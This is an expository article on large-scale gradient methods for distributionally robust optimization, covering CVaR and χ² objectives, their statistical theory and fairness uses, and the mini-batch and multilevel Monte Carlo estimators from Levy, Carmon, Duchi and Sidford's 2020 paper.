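# Yair Carmon's work on large-scale methods for distributionally robust optimization

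## What distributionally robust optimization minimizes, and Duchi's statistical work on it

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst data distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, instead of its average loss on the training examples. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (NeurIPS 2020), by Daniel Levy, Yair Carmon, John Duchi and Aaron Sidford, gives gradient methods for two common forms of DRO with convex losses. The number of gradient evaluations these methods need depends on neither the number of training examples nor the number of model parameters. Levy and Carmon contributed equally to the paper. Carmon, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, finished his PhD at Stanford in 2020 with Duchi and Sidford as advisers.

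The 2020 paper is about computation. The objectives are older, and much of the statistical case for minimizing them comes from Duchi's earlier work.

### The objectives

Write $s_1,\dots,s_N$ for the training examples, $x$ for the model's parameters and $\ell(x;s)$ for the loss of the model on example $s$. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses $x$ to minimize the average

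$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x;s_i),$$

in which every example has weight $1/N$. DRO instead chooses $x$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(x;P_0)=\sup\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x;S)]\ :\ Q\in\mathcal{U}(P_0)\,\big\}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the training distribution, which for now puts equal probability on each of the $N$ examples. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(P_0)$ contains the distributions near $P_0$ that the model should be protected against. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is the average over examples $S$ drawn from the distribution $Q$, and the supremum is the largest such average over all $Q$ in the set. The user fixes the set before training, but the worst distribution in it changes with $x$. In the forms of DRO that matter here, each $Q$ reweights the training examples with nonnegative weights $q_1,\dots,q_N$ that sum to one, so the expected loss under $Q$ is $\sum_i q_i\,\ell(x;s_i)$.

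Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard measure of risk for financial portfolios, comes from a cap on the individual weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CVaR}}(x;P_0)=\sup_{q}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^N q_i\,\ell(x;s_i)\ :\ q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha N}\ \text{for all } i\Big\}.$$

The level $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The worst choice of weights puts as much weight as the cap allows on the examples with the highest losses, so CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. At $\alpha=1$ the cap forces all the weights to be equal, so the objective is the same as in ERM.

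The other family measures how far the weights as a whole depart from uniform, through the χ² divergence

$$D_{\chi^2}(q)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Nq_i-1)^2 .$$

This is zero when every weight is $1/N$ and grows with the square of the departure. (The factor ½ is a convention, and some papers leave it out.) The χ² constraint of size $\rho$ allows every $q$ with $D_{\chi^2}(q)\le\rho$. The χ² penalty of strength $\lambda$ drops the hard limit and charges for the divergence:

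$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi^2\text{-pen}}(x;P_0)=\sup_{q}\Big\{\sum_i q_i\,\ell(x;s_i)-\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_i (Nq_i-1)^2\Big\}.$$

A larger $\rho$ means more robustness, and so does a smaller $\lambda$.

Group DRO is a related method for data with known groups. It minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group, so it needs a group label for each training example.

To see how the objectives differ, suppose that at the current $x$, eight of ten examples have loss 0.1 and the other two have loss 2.0.

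| Objective | Weight on each hard example | Weight on each easy example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.48 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.86 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.500 | 0 | 2.00 |
| χ² constraint, ρ = 1 | 0.383 | 0.029 | 1.55 |
| χ² penalty, λ = 1 | 0.252 | 0.062 | 0.77 |

With $\alpha=0.2$ the cap on each weight is one half, so the two hard examples get all the weight. The χ² constraint with $\rho=1$ puts most of the weight on the hard examples but leaves about 23% on the eight easy ones. The penalty's value of 0.77 has the divergence term subtracted, so it is not comparable with the other values as an average loss. The weights matter for training because the gradient of a robust objective is $\sum_i q_i\nabla\ell(x;s_i)$, where the $q_i$ are the worst-case weights. A gradient step on CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ would therefore use only the two hard examples.

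### Subgroups without labels

The same weights link DRO to fairness and to performance on minorities. If a subgroup makes up a share $a$ of the data, its average loss is the weighted loss with weight $1/(aN)$ on each member and zero on everyone else. When $a\ge\alpha$, these weights respect the CVaR cap, so the supremum is at least as large as the subgroup's loss. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is therefore an upper bound on the average loss of every subgroup with at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, even if no one has identified the subgroup or recorded its members. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$.

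For the χ² constraint, one substitutes the subgroup's weights into the divergence and obtains

$$D_{\chi^2}=\frac12\Big(\frac1a-1\Big).$$

A constraint of size $\rho$ thus covers every subgroup that makes up at least $1/(1+2\rho)$ of the data. With $\rho=1$, that share is one third. The hard pair in the example is only a fifth of the data, so the constraint gave 1.55, less than the pair's true loss of 2.0. Covering the pair would require $\rho=2$.

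Smaller groups get extra weight, but the robust loss is not an upper bound on their average loss. If a group holds 1% of the data, CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ can raise its share to 5% at most, and the χ² constraint with $\rho=1$ can raise it to about 15%. A model could still fail badly on such a group while the robust loss stayed moderate. Reweighting also gives no protection on inputs absent from the training data, because it only changes the weights of examples already there. Uncertainty sets built on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move, do include distributions on new inputs, but Duchi and Namkoong point out that tractable versions exist only under restrictive conditions.

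The protection also covers every large enough subset, including those that match no real group. The worst fifth of a dataset may be a linguistic minority or just mislabeled examples. This ambiguity recurs throughout the literature.

### One formula, two kinds of radius

The bounds so far concern losses on the training sample. Duchi works in both statistics and electrical engineering at Stanford, and since 2016 he and several co-authors have studied what one can infer about the population from a finite sample. Their papers use nearly the same objective for two purposes, depending on whether the uncertainty set shrinks as data accumulate.

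When the radius is $\rho/N$, the goal is a low loss on the original distribution, and the uncertainty set accounts for sampling error. In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) used such sets to build confidence intervals for the lowest average loss that any parameter choice can achieve on the population. The upper end of the interval is the minimized worst-case loss over the set, and the lower end is the minimized best-case loss. They set $\rho$ from a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which makes the interval's coverage converge to exactly the nominal level as $N$ grows. Such a set gives almost no protection against a shift in the population. For 95% confidence and 10,000 examples, the radius is about 0.0002 in the convention used above, and by the share formula the set covers only subgroups that contain more than 99.96%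 of the data.

What it does offer is a form of regularization. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, showed that for bounded losses the robust loss with radius $\rho/N$ equals

$$\text{average loss}+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{N}\cdot\text{variance of the loss}}$$

up to an error of order $1/N$, and equals it exactly when the losses vary enough. The argument is short. Write each weight as $1/N$ plus a deviation. The χ² constraint limits the sum of the squared deviations, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the best use of that budget is to make each deviation proportional to how far the example's loss lies above or below the average. The formula is exact as long as no weight turns negative. In the ten-example case the variance is 0.5776, and a total radius of 1 in place of $\rho/N$ gives $0.48+\sqrt{2\times0.5776}\approx1.55$, the value in the table.

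Directly adding the standard deviation to the average loss usually makes the problem non-convex, even when the loss is convex. The robust loss remains convex because it is a supremum of convex functions. Duchi and Namkoong proved that its minimizer trades average loss against variance nearly optimally, and they gave an example in which its excess loss falls at rate $\log N/N$, compared with only $1/\sqrt N$ for ERM. They also acknowledge that the method loses some efficiency in classical problems where the statistical model is correct.

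### A fixed radius and its price

Protection against shift needs a radius that stays put as $N$ grows. This is the setting of the 2018 paper, and also of the 2020 algorithms. Duchi and Namkoong worked with a family of divergences indexed by a number $k>1$, which describes how fast the divergence grows: increasing the probability of an event by a large factor $t$ costs an amount of order $t^k$. The χ² divergence is the case $k=2$. With $k_*=k/(k-1)$, the worst-case loss has the dual form

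$$\sup_{Q:\,D_k(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\},$$

where $D_k$ is the divergence, $\eta$ is a threshold, and $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. The search over distributions has become a search over a single number. At the best threshold only losses above $\eta$ count, and larger excesses count more than proportionally when $k_*>1$. CVaR has the same form with $k_*=1$ and the factor $1/\alpha$ in front.

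In the ten-example case with the χ² constraint at $\rho=1$, the best threshold is about −0.06, which is below every loss, so all ten examples keep some weight. At $\rho=2$, the threshold rises to 0.1, so the eight easy examples get zero weight and the value is 2.0.

Duchi and Namkoong also asked how many examples it takes to minimize the population's worst-case loss. For bounded losses, they proved that minimizing the robust loss of the sample comes within order

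$$N^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}$$

of the optimum, up to logarithmic factors, and that no procedure can improve on this exponent for all distributions. When $k=2$, $k_*$ is also 2 and the rate is $N^{-1/2}$, the same as for estimating an ordinary average. When $k=1.5$, $k_*$ is 3 and the rate drops to $N^{-1/3}$. To cut the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data in the χ² case and 1,000 times as much at $k=1.5$. The difficulty comes from rare events with high loss. A slowly growing divergence lets the worst distribution inflate such an event enormously, and a sample may contain only a handful of instances from which to judge it.

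These are worst-case rates. If the robust objective is smooth enough near its minimum, the estimated parameters converge at the usual $N^{-1/2}$ rate, and their limiting distribution is normal, so one can compute confidence intervals. The paper gives less guidance on how to choose $k$ and $\rho$, which it calls an important open question. One heuristic it suggests is to sort the data by the value to be predicted, split it into five groups, and keep the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group.

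They did work out how the solution changes in simple mixtures as robustness increases. Suppose the data come from several hidden groups, each scattered around its own mean, and the task is to estimate one central point under squared loss. ERM returns the average of the group means, weighted by each group's share of the data. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the CVaR solution moves to the point that minimizes the largest distance to any group mean. With 90% of the data around 0 and 10% around 1, the estimate moves from 0.1 to 0.5, and the procedure does not use group labels.

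### Fairness without group labels

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned this property into a fairness method to address a feedback loop. For example, a speech recognizer that works poorly for speakers with a minority accent drives some of them away, so the next round of training data contains fewer of them and the retrained model works even worse for them. They showed that ERM can start this loop even when the initial model is fair. In one example, the model estimates a mean for two groups of equal size, with data at −1 and 1. The estimate 0 gives both groups the same loss, but if users stay with probability $e^{-\text{loss}}$, any small imbalance grows and the groups become unequal in size.

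Their remedy was the χ² constraint, with a radius that depends on a lower bound $\alpha_{\min}$ on the smallest group's share. The robust loss then bounds the loss of every group. They defined the divergence without the factor ½ and used the radius $(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$. For a smallest group of 20%, this corresponds to $\rho=8$ in the convention used here. The subgroup calculation above needs only $\rho=2$, so their guarantee is valid but more conservative than necessary.

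To test the idea on people, they trained text-autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, mixed in five proportions, once with ERM and once with DRO. A thousand crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, rated it, and said whether they would keep using it. The team used these answers to simulate how the two user groups would change over time. In the simulation, DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but left the majority slightly worse off. The workers' comments suggest that part of the gain came from a preference for slang completions, a preference that the training loss did not measure.

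Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that the method can fail when an adversary plants outliers that look just like a minority group with high losses. The bound is also loose when a group with a low average loss has a tail of very high losses, because DRO then focuses on that tail rather than on a group with a higher average loss. They considered the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the minority that DRO implicitly protects may not be the one that has historically faced discrimination.

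### Shifts in the inputs alone

Part of this looseness comes from letting inputs and labels shift together. Suppose labels have 20% random noise, so that a classifier errs on a fifth of the cases for every kind of input. CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ on the 0–1 loss still equals 1, because the worst fifth of the data consists of exactly the mistakes. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) addresses this problem by letting only the distribution of the input $X$ (the covariates) change, while the distribution of the label $Y$ given $X$ stays fixed. The objective becomes the CVaR of the conditional expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]$, which averages out the label noise before taking the worst subgroup. In the noisy example it equals 0.2, the error rate for every kind of input.

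The restriction makes estimation harder. Most datasets contain each input only once, and the expected loss at an input is hard to estimate from a single label. Duchi and his coauthors therefore assumed that this expected loss varies smoothly with $X$, so that labels at nearby inputs can be used in place of repeated labels, and they minimized an upper bound on the worst subgroup's loss. The excess over the bound's best value shrinks at rate $N^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $p$ sets how conservative the bound is. With $p=2$ and $d=10$ the rate is $N^{-1/11}$, and halving the error could take about 2,000 times as much data. In their experiments the method did far better than this in high dimensions, and they conjectured that the guarantee is pessimistic.

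The method also assumes that the relation between input and label is the same in every group. This can fail when predicting reoffending from the type of crime, because unmeasured factors such as income may change that relation from one group to another. Duchi and colleagues extended the method to allow bounded violations of the assumption. DRO over the joint distribution requires neither this assumption nor smoothness, and it is the version that the 2020 algorithms address.

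### Sample sizes: the 2026 results

Two papers from 2026 answer many of the statistical questions. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, showed that whether one sample size can suffice for all distributions depends on how fast the divergence grows. If the penalty for multiplying an event's probability by $t$ grows at most linearly in $t$, as with total variation and Hellinger distance, no sample size is enough. For any $N$ there is an event so rare that a sample of $N$ examples will probably miss it, yet the worst distribution in the set gives it a substantial probability. With faster growth, a finite sample size suffices, and Li proved matching upper and lower bounds for CVaR, the χ² divergence and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both forms of DRO in the 2020 paper use divergences that grow fast enough.

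Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, studied binary classification with the 0–1 loss. The worst-case error then depends only on the ordinary error $p$. For the χ² constraint it is

$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}\quad\text{for } p<\frac{1}{1+2\rho},$$

and 1 for any larger $p$. A classifier with 5% ordinary error has a worst-case error of about 36% at $\rho=1$. They showed that reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes a number of examples of order $\varepsilon^{-\max(k_*,2)}$ at a fixed radius, up to logarithmic factors. This agrees with Duchi and Namkoong's exponent, extends it to every class of classifiers with finite VC dimension (a standard measure of a class's complexity), and recovers the ordinary rates as $\rho$ goes to zero. For the χ² divergence, earlier bounds had left the answer somewhere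 between $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and $\varepsilon^{-4}$. It is $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

The same analysis shows that, with the 0–1 loss, DRO gives no reason to prefer a different classifier from ERM's. The worst-case error never decreases as the ordinary error rises, so a classifier that minimizes the ordinary training error also minimizes the robust one, and ERM already attains these rates. Any advantage of DRO has to come from losses that depend on how severe a mistake is, such as the logistic loss, where a different weighting can change which model is best. The convex losses in the 2020 paper include these.

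### The missing optimizer

With graded losses, the robust problem is a separate optimization problem, and it lacked a good solver for large datasets. Duchi and Namkoong's experiments used interior-point solvers for small problems and full-batch gradient descent for samples of up to about 100,000. Full-batch gradient descent evaluates all $N$ examples at every step, because the worst-case weight of one example depends on the losses of all the others. It computes on the order of $N\varepsilon^{-2}$ single-example gradients to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for stochastic gradient descent on the ERM objective. With a million examples and $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, that is ten billion gradients compared with ten thousand.

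Small random batches reduce the computation ERM needs, but they distort a robust objective. In the ten-example case, a batch of one leaves nothing to reweight, so the average over such batches is 0.48, although CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is 2.0. For CVaR, the dual form avoids this distortion by turning the problem into an ordinary average over the data with one extra variable, and it requires computation of order $\alpha^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}$. The corresponding method for the χ² constraint is unstable, and Namkoong and Duchi reported in 2016 that it fails to converge in practice. They proposed an alternative that needs about $(1+\rho N)\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradients. As Levy and colleagues note, this is optimal when $\rho$ is of order $1/N$, the regime of confidence intervals and variance regularization. At the fixed radius needed to protect against shift, it is no better than a full pass over the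 data at every step. The other known bounds on computation for the χ² constraint grew with either the number of examples or the number of parameters.

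## Theory: gradient estimates whose cost does not grow with the dataset

Stochastic gradient descent works for ERM because every example has the same weight. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the single-example gradients, so the gradient at one random example is an unbiased estimate of it, whatever the size of the dataset. In DRO, an example's weight depends on all the other losses. Under CVaR, an example with loss 0.8 gets the maximum weight if it is among the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data and usually none otherwise. A small random batch is not enough to determine whether the example is in that fraction, so a gradient computed from the batch alone is biased.

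Levy and colleagues analyzed two gradient estimators that use random samples. The mini-batch estimator is biased, and they bounded its bias. The multilevel Monte Carlo (MLMC) estimator has the same expected value as an estimate from a very large batch but usually draws only a few examples.

Their guarantees assume that the parameters $x$ lie in a closed convex set of diameter at most $R$. The loss must be convex in $x$, take values between 0 and $B$, and be $G$-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance in $x$. In the published reviews of Levy and colleagues' paper, one referee called the bounded loss restrictive and suggested assuming only a bounded domain. The two assumptions are close because a Lipschitz loss cannot vary much over a bounded domain, and $B$ only has to bound the difference between two examples' losses at the same $x$. Convexity matters for the convergence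 guarantees, but the bounds on bias and variance hold without it.

### The mini-batch estimator

Each step of the method has three parts:

1. Draw $n$ examples $S_1,\dots,S_n$ independently from the training distribution.
2. Compute their losses and find the worst-case weights $q_1^\star,\dots,q_n^\star$ within the batch, as if the batch were the whole dataset.
3. Move $x$ against the weighted gradient $\sum_{i} q_i^\star\nabla\ell(x;S_i)$, and project back onto the domain if necessary.

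For CVaR, sorting the losses is enough to find the weights. The $\alpha n$ highest losses each get weight $1/(\alpha n)$, so the estimator is the average of their gradients. If $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the next example gets the remaining weight, and if $\alpha n\le 1$, the highest loss gets all the weight. Kawaguchi and Lu proposed nearly the same update in 2020 under the name Ordered SGD, but did not connect it to CVaR.

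For the χ² penalty the weights are

$$q_i^\star=\frac{(\ell(x;S_i)-\eta)_+}{\lambda n},$$

where the threshold $\eta$ is the value that makes them sum to one. Sorting the losses or a bisection search finds it. In either case the extra work is small next to computing $n$ gradients of a model with many parameters.

The ten-example case, with eight losses of 0.1, two of 2.0 and $\alpha=0.2$, illustrates the bias. With a batch of five, the estimator puts all the weight on the highest loss in the batch. The batch contains no hard example with probability $0.8^5\approx0.33$, and the estimator then returns the gradient of an easy example, whose true worst-case weight is zero. The average robust loss over batches of five is 1.38, while the true CVaR is 2.0.

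That average, taken over all batches of size $n$, is the surrogate objective

$$\overline{\mathcal L}(x;n)=\mathbb E\,\mathcal L(x;S_1,\dots,S_n).$$

The mini-batch estimator is unbiased for the surrogate's gradient, because the average of the batch gradients is the gradient of the average batch loss. Stochastic gradient descent with this estimator therefore minimizes the surrogate, and its usual theory applies. The remaining step is to show that the surrogate is close to the true objective.

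It can only err on the low side. In the dual form of CVaR,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CVaR}}(x;P_0)=\inf_\eta\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{(\ell(x;S_i)-\eta)_+}{\alpha}+\eta\Big)\Big],$$

one threshold $\eta$ has to serve for all batches. The surrogate has the infimum inside the expectation, so each batch has its own best threshold, and the result is at most as large. The same argument covers both χ² objectives.

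The surrogate never exceeds the true objective, so its error enters the guarantee only once. Suppose the surrogate is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true objective at every $x$, and its value at some point is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its minimum. The true objective at that point is then at most $\varepsilon$ above the surrogate's minimum, which is no higher than the true minimum.

### How fast the bias shrinks

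If a loss is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, its CVaR at level $\alpha=0.1$ is 1, because the worst tenth of the data is exactly the set of examples with loss 1. A batch of $n$ examples, $K$ of which have loss 1, has CVaR $\min\{1, K/(0.1n)\}$. This value is too low when the batch has too few hard examples, but it is never above 1, so no overestimates offset the underestimates. The average batch CVaR is therefore below the true value, and the gap shrinks only as fast as the sampling error, at rate $1/\sqrt n$.

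A loss spread evenly between 0 and 1 behaves much better at the same $\alpha$. Its true CVaR is 0.95.

| Batch size | Surrogate, 0-or-1 loss | Gap | Surrogate, evenly spread loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.349 | 0.909 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.946 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0.950 | 0.0004 |

Reducing the gap to 0.01 takes a batch of about 14,000 with the 0-or-1 loss, but 50 is enough with the evenly spread loss.

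Levy and colleagues proved upper bounds on the gap that hold at every $x$, up to constant factors:

| Objective | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| CVaR | $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ |
| χ² constraint | $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log n/n}$ |
| χ² penalty | $B^2/(\lambda n)$ |

For CVaR, they wrote the gap as a sum of binomial tail probabilities and bounded each one. The bound for the χ² constraint follows from this because the constrained objective is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different levels. Examples with 0-or-1 losses show that, without further assumptions, none of the three bounds can improve by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. In the hard cases, the share of examples with high loss is $\alpha$ for CVaR and $1/(1+2\rho)$ for the constraint, which is the size of the smallest subgroup that the objective fully covers. The constants can still be loose. For CVaR, the proof gives a bound of $3B/\sqrt{\alpha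 n}$, which is 0.95 for the 0-or-1 loss at $n=100$, about eight times the actual gap.

The penalty has a faster rate because its value changes smoothly with the makeup of the batch, so errors in opposite directions cancel to first order. When $\lambda\ge B$, the average gap between the batch and full-dataset robust losses can be calculated exactly. No example's weight reaches zero, so the robust loss equals the average loss plus the variance divided by $2\lambda$. The variance within a batch of $n$ is on average $(n-1)/n$ times the true variance, so the gap is the true variance divided by $2\lambda n$. In the ten-example case with $\lambda=2$ and $n=10$, the gap is 0.014. The standard correction for sample variance would remove it.

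The evenly spread loss is one case of a more general improvement. If the inverse of the loss's cumulative distribution function is Lipschitz with constant $G_{\text{icdf}}$, the gap is at most of order $G_{\text{icdf}}/n$ for every objective of this kind, however large the uncertainty set. This means that the losses fill the range between the lowest and the highest without gaps. The condition fails when the losses form two separate clusters. Strictly, it also fails for any finite dataset, but there it is enough that neighbouring losses, once sorted, are at most $G_{\text{icdf}}/N$ apart. For CVaR, the condition only matters near the cutoff between the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses and the rest. A dataset violates it there if a distinct hard subgroup makes up exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and such subgroups are one of the reasons for using DRO.

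Neither $N$ nor the number of parameters $d$ appears in any of these bounds. Another NeurIPS referee of the paper by Levy and colleagues found this hard to understand intuitively. At a fixed $x$, the robust loss depends on the model only through the distribution of a single number, the loss, so the batch size needed to estimate it does not depend on $d$. Since the method draws a new batch at every step, only the average over batches has to be accurate at each $x$. Drawing one subsample at the start and optimizing on it would instead require that subsample to be representative for all $x$ at once. For the χ² constraint, Duchi and Namkoong's analysis requires a subsample of order $\rho^2d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$, and full-batch descent on it takes $\rho^2d\,\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradients.

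### Variance and acceleration

Because the weights in a batch sum to one, the mini-batch estimate has norm at most $G$, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of $(GR)^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps. The bias bounds require batches of order $B^2/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ for CVaR and $B^2/(\lambda\varepsilon)$ for the χ² penalty. Multiplying steps by batch size gives gradient complexities of $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-4}$ and $\lambda^{-1}\varepsilon^{-3}$ respectively, omitting factors of $G$, $R$ and $B$. Both are independent of $N$, but for small $\varepsilon$ they are much larger than the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ complexity of ERM.

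This count makes no use of the fact that large batches give less noisy gradients. Levy and colleagues showed that the variance of the estimate is at most of order

$$\frac{G^2}{\alpha n}\ \text{ for CVaR}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{G^2(1+B/\lambda)}{n}\ \text{ for the χ² penalty}.$$

The factor $1/n$ is routine for ordinary averages but needs an argument here, because replacing one example changes the weights of all the others. These weights depend on a shared threshold. Raising it can only lower the other weights or leave them unchanged, and lowering it has the opposite effect, so the other weights all move in the same direction. Since the total weight is fixed, their combined change is equal in size to the change at the replaced position. One replacement therefore has a small effect as long as no example tends to have a very large weight, and the χ² divergence of the worst-case weights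 limits how large they tend to be. The variance bound fails with the hard χ² constraint.

Nesterov's accelerated gradient method turns low variance into fewer steps. After $T$ steps its error is of order

$$\frac{\Lambda R^2}{T^2}+\frac{\sigma R}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimate and $\Lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the objective's gradient. With large batches $\sigma$ is small, and the number of steps can drop from order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-1}$.

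Acceleration needs a smooth objective, but CVaR has kinks where an example crosses the cutoff. Adding a small Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength $\mu$ smooths these kinks and lowers the objective by at most $\mu\log(1/\alpha)$, so one chooses $\mu$ to make this change of order $\varepsilon$. The single-example losses must also be smooth, but only weakly, since their gradients may have a Lipschitz constant as large as $G^2/\varepsilon$. One can smooth a loss such as the hinge loss to this degree while changing it by at most order $\varepsilon$.

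The accelerated method has a complexity of $\lambda^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ for the χ² penalty. For CVaR, its complexity is $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-3}$ in general, and $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ if the gap-free condition holds and $\alpha$ is small enough.

### The multilevel Monte Carlo estimator

To remove these conditions, Levy and colleagues turned to a technique that Blanchet and Glynn had proposed in 2015 for estimating quantities that are biased in any finite sample. The estimate starts from a small batch and adds a randomly chosen correction. Let $n_0$ be the small batch size and $n=2^{j_{\max}}n_0$ the large one whose accuracy is the goal. Draw a level $J$ from $1,\dots,j_{\max}$ with probabilities $q(j)=2^{-j}$, doubled for the last level so that they sum to one. Then draw $k=2^Jn_0$ examples and compute

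$$\widehat{\mathcal M}=g_{\text{small}}+\frac{1}{q(J)}\Big(g_{\text{all}}-\frac{g_{\text{first}}+g_{\text{second}}}{2}\Big).$$

Each $g$ is a mini-batch estimate: $g_{\text{small}}$ uses the first $n_0$ examples, $g_{\text{all}}$ uses all $k$, and $g_{\text{first}}$ and $g_{\text{second}}$ use the two halves of the $k$ examples. The term in parentheses is the correction. Its expected value is $\nabla\overline{\mathcal L}(x;k)-\nabla\overline{\mathcal L}(x;k/2)$, the change in the surrogate's gradient when the batch size doubles. Dividing by $q(J)$ cancels the probability of drawing that level, so in expectation every level counts exactly once:

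$$\mathbb E\,\widehat{\mathcal M}=\nabla\overline{\mathcal L}(x;n_0)+\sum_{j=1}^{j_{\max}}\Big(\nabla\overline{\mathcal L}(x;2^jn_0)-\nabla\overline{\mathcal L}(x;2^{j-1}n_0)\Big)=\nabla\overline{\mathcal L}(x;n).$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate batch size appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The estimator therefore has exactly the same bias as one computed from a batch of size $n$.

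The expected number of examples is much smaller than $n$. Level $j$ uses $2^jn_0$ examples with probability $2^{-j}$ and so contributes $n_0$ to the average, and the last level contributes $2n_0$. The total is

$$n_0\big(1+\log_2(n/n_0)\big).$$

For $n_0=10$ and $n=5{,}120$ there are nine levels, and a step uses 100 examples on average. Half of the steps use 20 examples, a quarter use 40, and one in 256 uses all 5,120.

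On that rare step the formula multiplies the correction by 256, so the variance could explode. It does not for CVaR and the χ² penalty, because the corrections shrink as the batches grow. In the first half of a batch, the worst-case weights computed from the half alone differ from those computed from the full batch, but the shared threshold again makes all the differences point the same way. Their sum depends only on how far the first half's share of the full batch's weight is from one half. For a random split, the square of that deviation is of order $1/k$. Each level's squared correction of order $1/(2^jn_0)$, multiplied by about $2^j$, contributes an amount of order $1/n_0$, and there are only $\log_2(n/n_0)$ levels. The resulting bound on the second moment is

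$$\mathbb E\|\widehat{\mathcal M}\|^2\le 2G^2\Big(1+\frac{2C}{n_0}\log_2\frac{n}{n_0}\Big),$$

with $C=1/\alpha-1$ for CVaR and $C=B/\lambda$ for the penalty.

At $\alpha=0.1$, with the batch sizes above, the bound on the MLMC estimator's second moment is about $34G^2$, compared with $G^2$ for the mini-batch estimator. The number of steps in the guarantee grows in proportion to this bound, so total work falls far less than the number of examples per step, which drops from 5,120 to 100. The product of the second moment, in units of $G^2$, and the examples per step is about 3,400 for MLMC and 5,120 for the mini-batch estimator. The advantage becomes large only when the target batch is very large. For $n$ of about 5.2 million, the products are roughly 14,000 and 5.2 million. In experiments, where small batches already had little effective bias, the mini-batch estimator was faster.

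The distribution of $J$ is the main change from the original technique. In *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo*, Blanchet, Glynn and Pei (2019) studied smooth quantities for which the two halves cancel the leading error, so the squared correction falls like $1/k^2$. They could then make high levels rarer, with probabilities proportional to $2^{-3j/2}$, and set no maximum level, while keeping the estimate unbiased and its variance and expected number of samples finite. For robust gradients the squared correction is only of order $1/k$, and with those probabilities the second moment would grow like $\sqrt{n/n_0}$. Making high levels more common than $2^{-j}$ would inflate the expected number of samples. Levy and colleagues therefore used $2^{-j}$, the only rate at which both quantities grow more slowly than any power of $n$, and stopped at a finite $n$ large enough to make the remaining bias harmless.

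### Complexity compared with earlier methods

With the MLMC estimator, ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs no acceleration, no smoothness and no condition on the distribution of losses. For CVaR it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in expectation after at most of order

$$\frac{(GR+B)^2}{\alpha\varepsilon^2}\,\log^2\frac{B^2}{\alpha\varepsilon^2}$$

gradient evaluations. The total cost is random because the batch sizes are, and it stays below this bound with probability at least $1-1/n$. For the χ² penalty, $1+B/\lambda$ replaces $1/\alpha$. Leaving out logarithms and the constants $G$, $R$ and $B$, the rates are $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ and $\lambda^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$, which lower bounds show to be optimal. Any $n_0$ up to about $\log n/\alpha$ gives the same total, and a larger value spreads it over fewer sequential steps.

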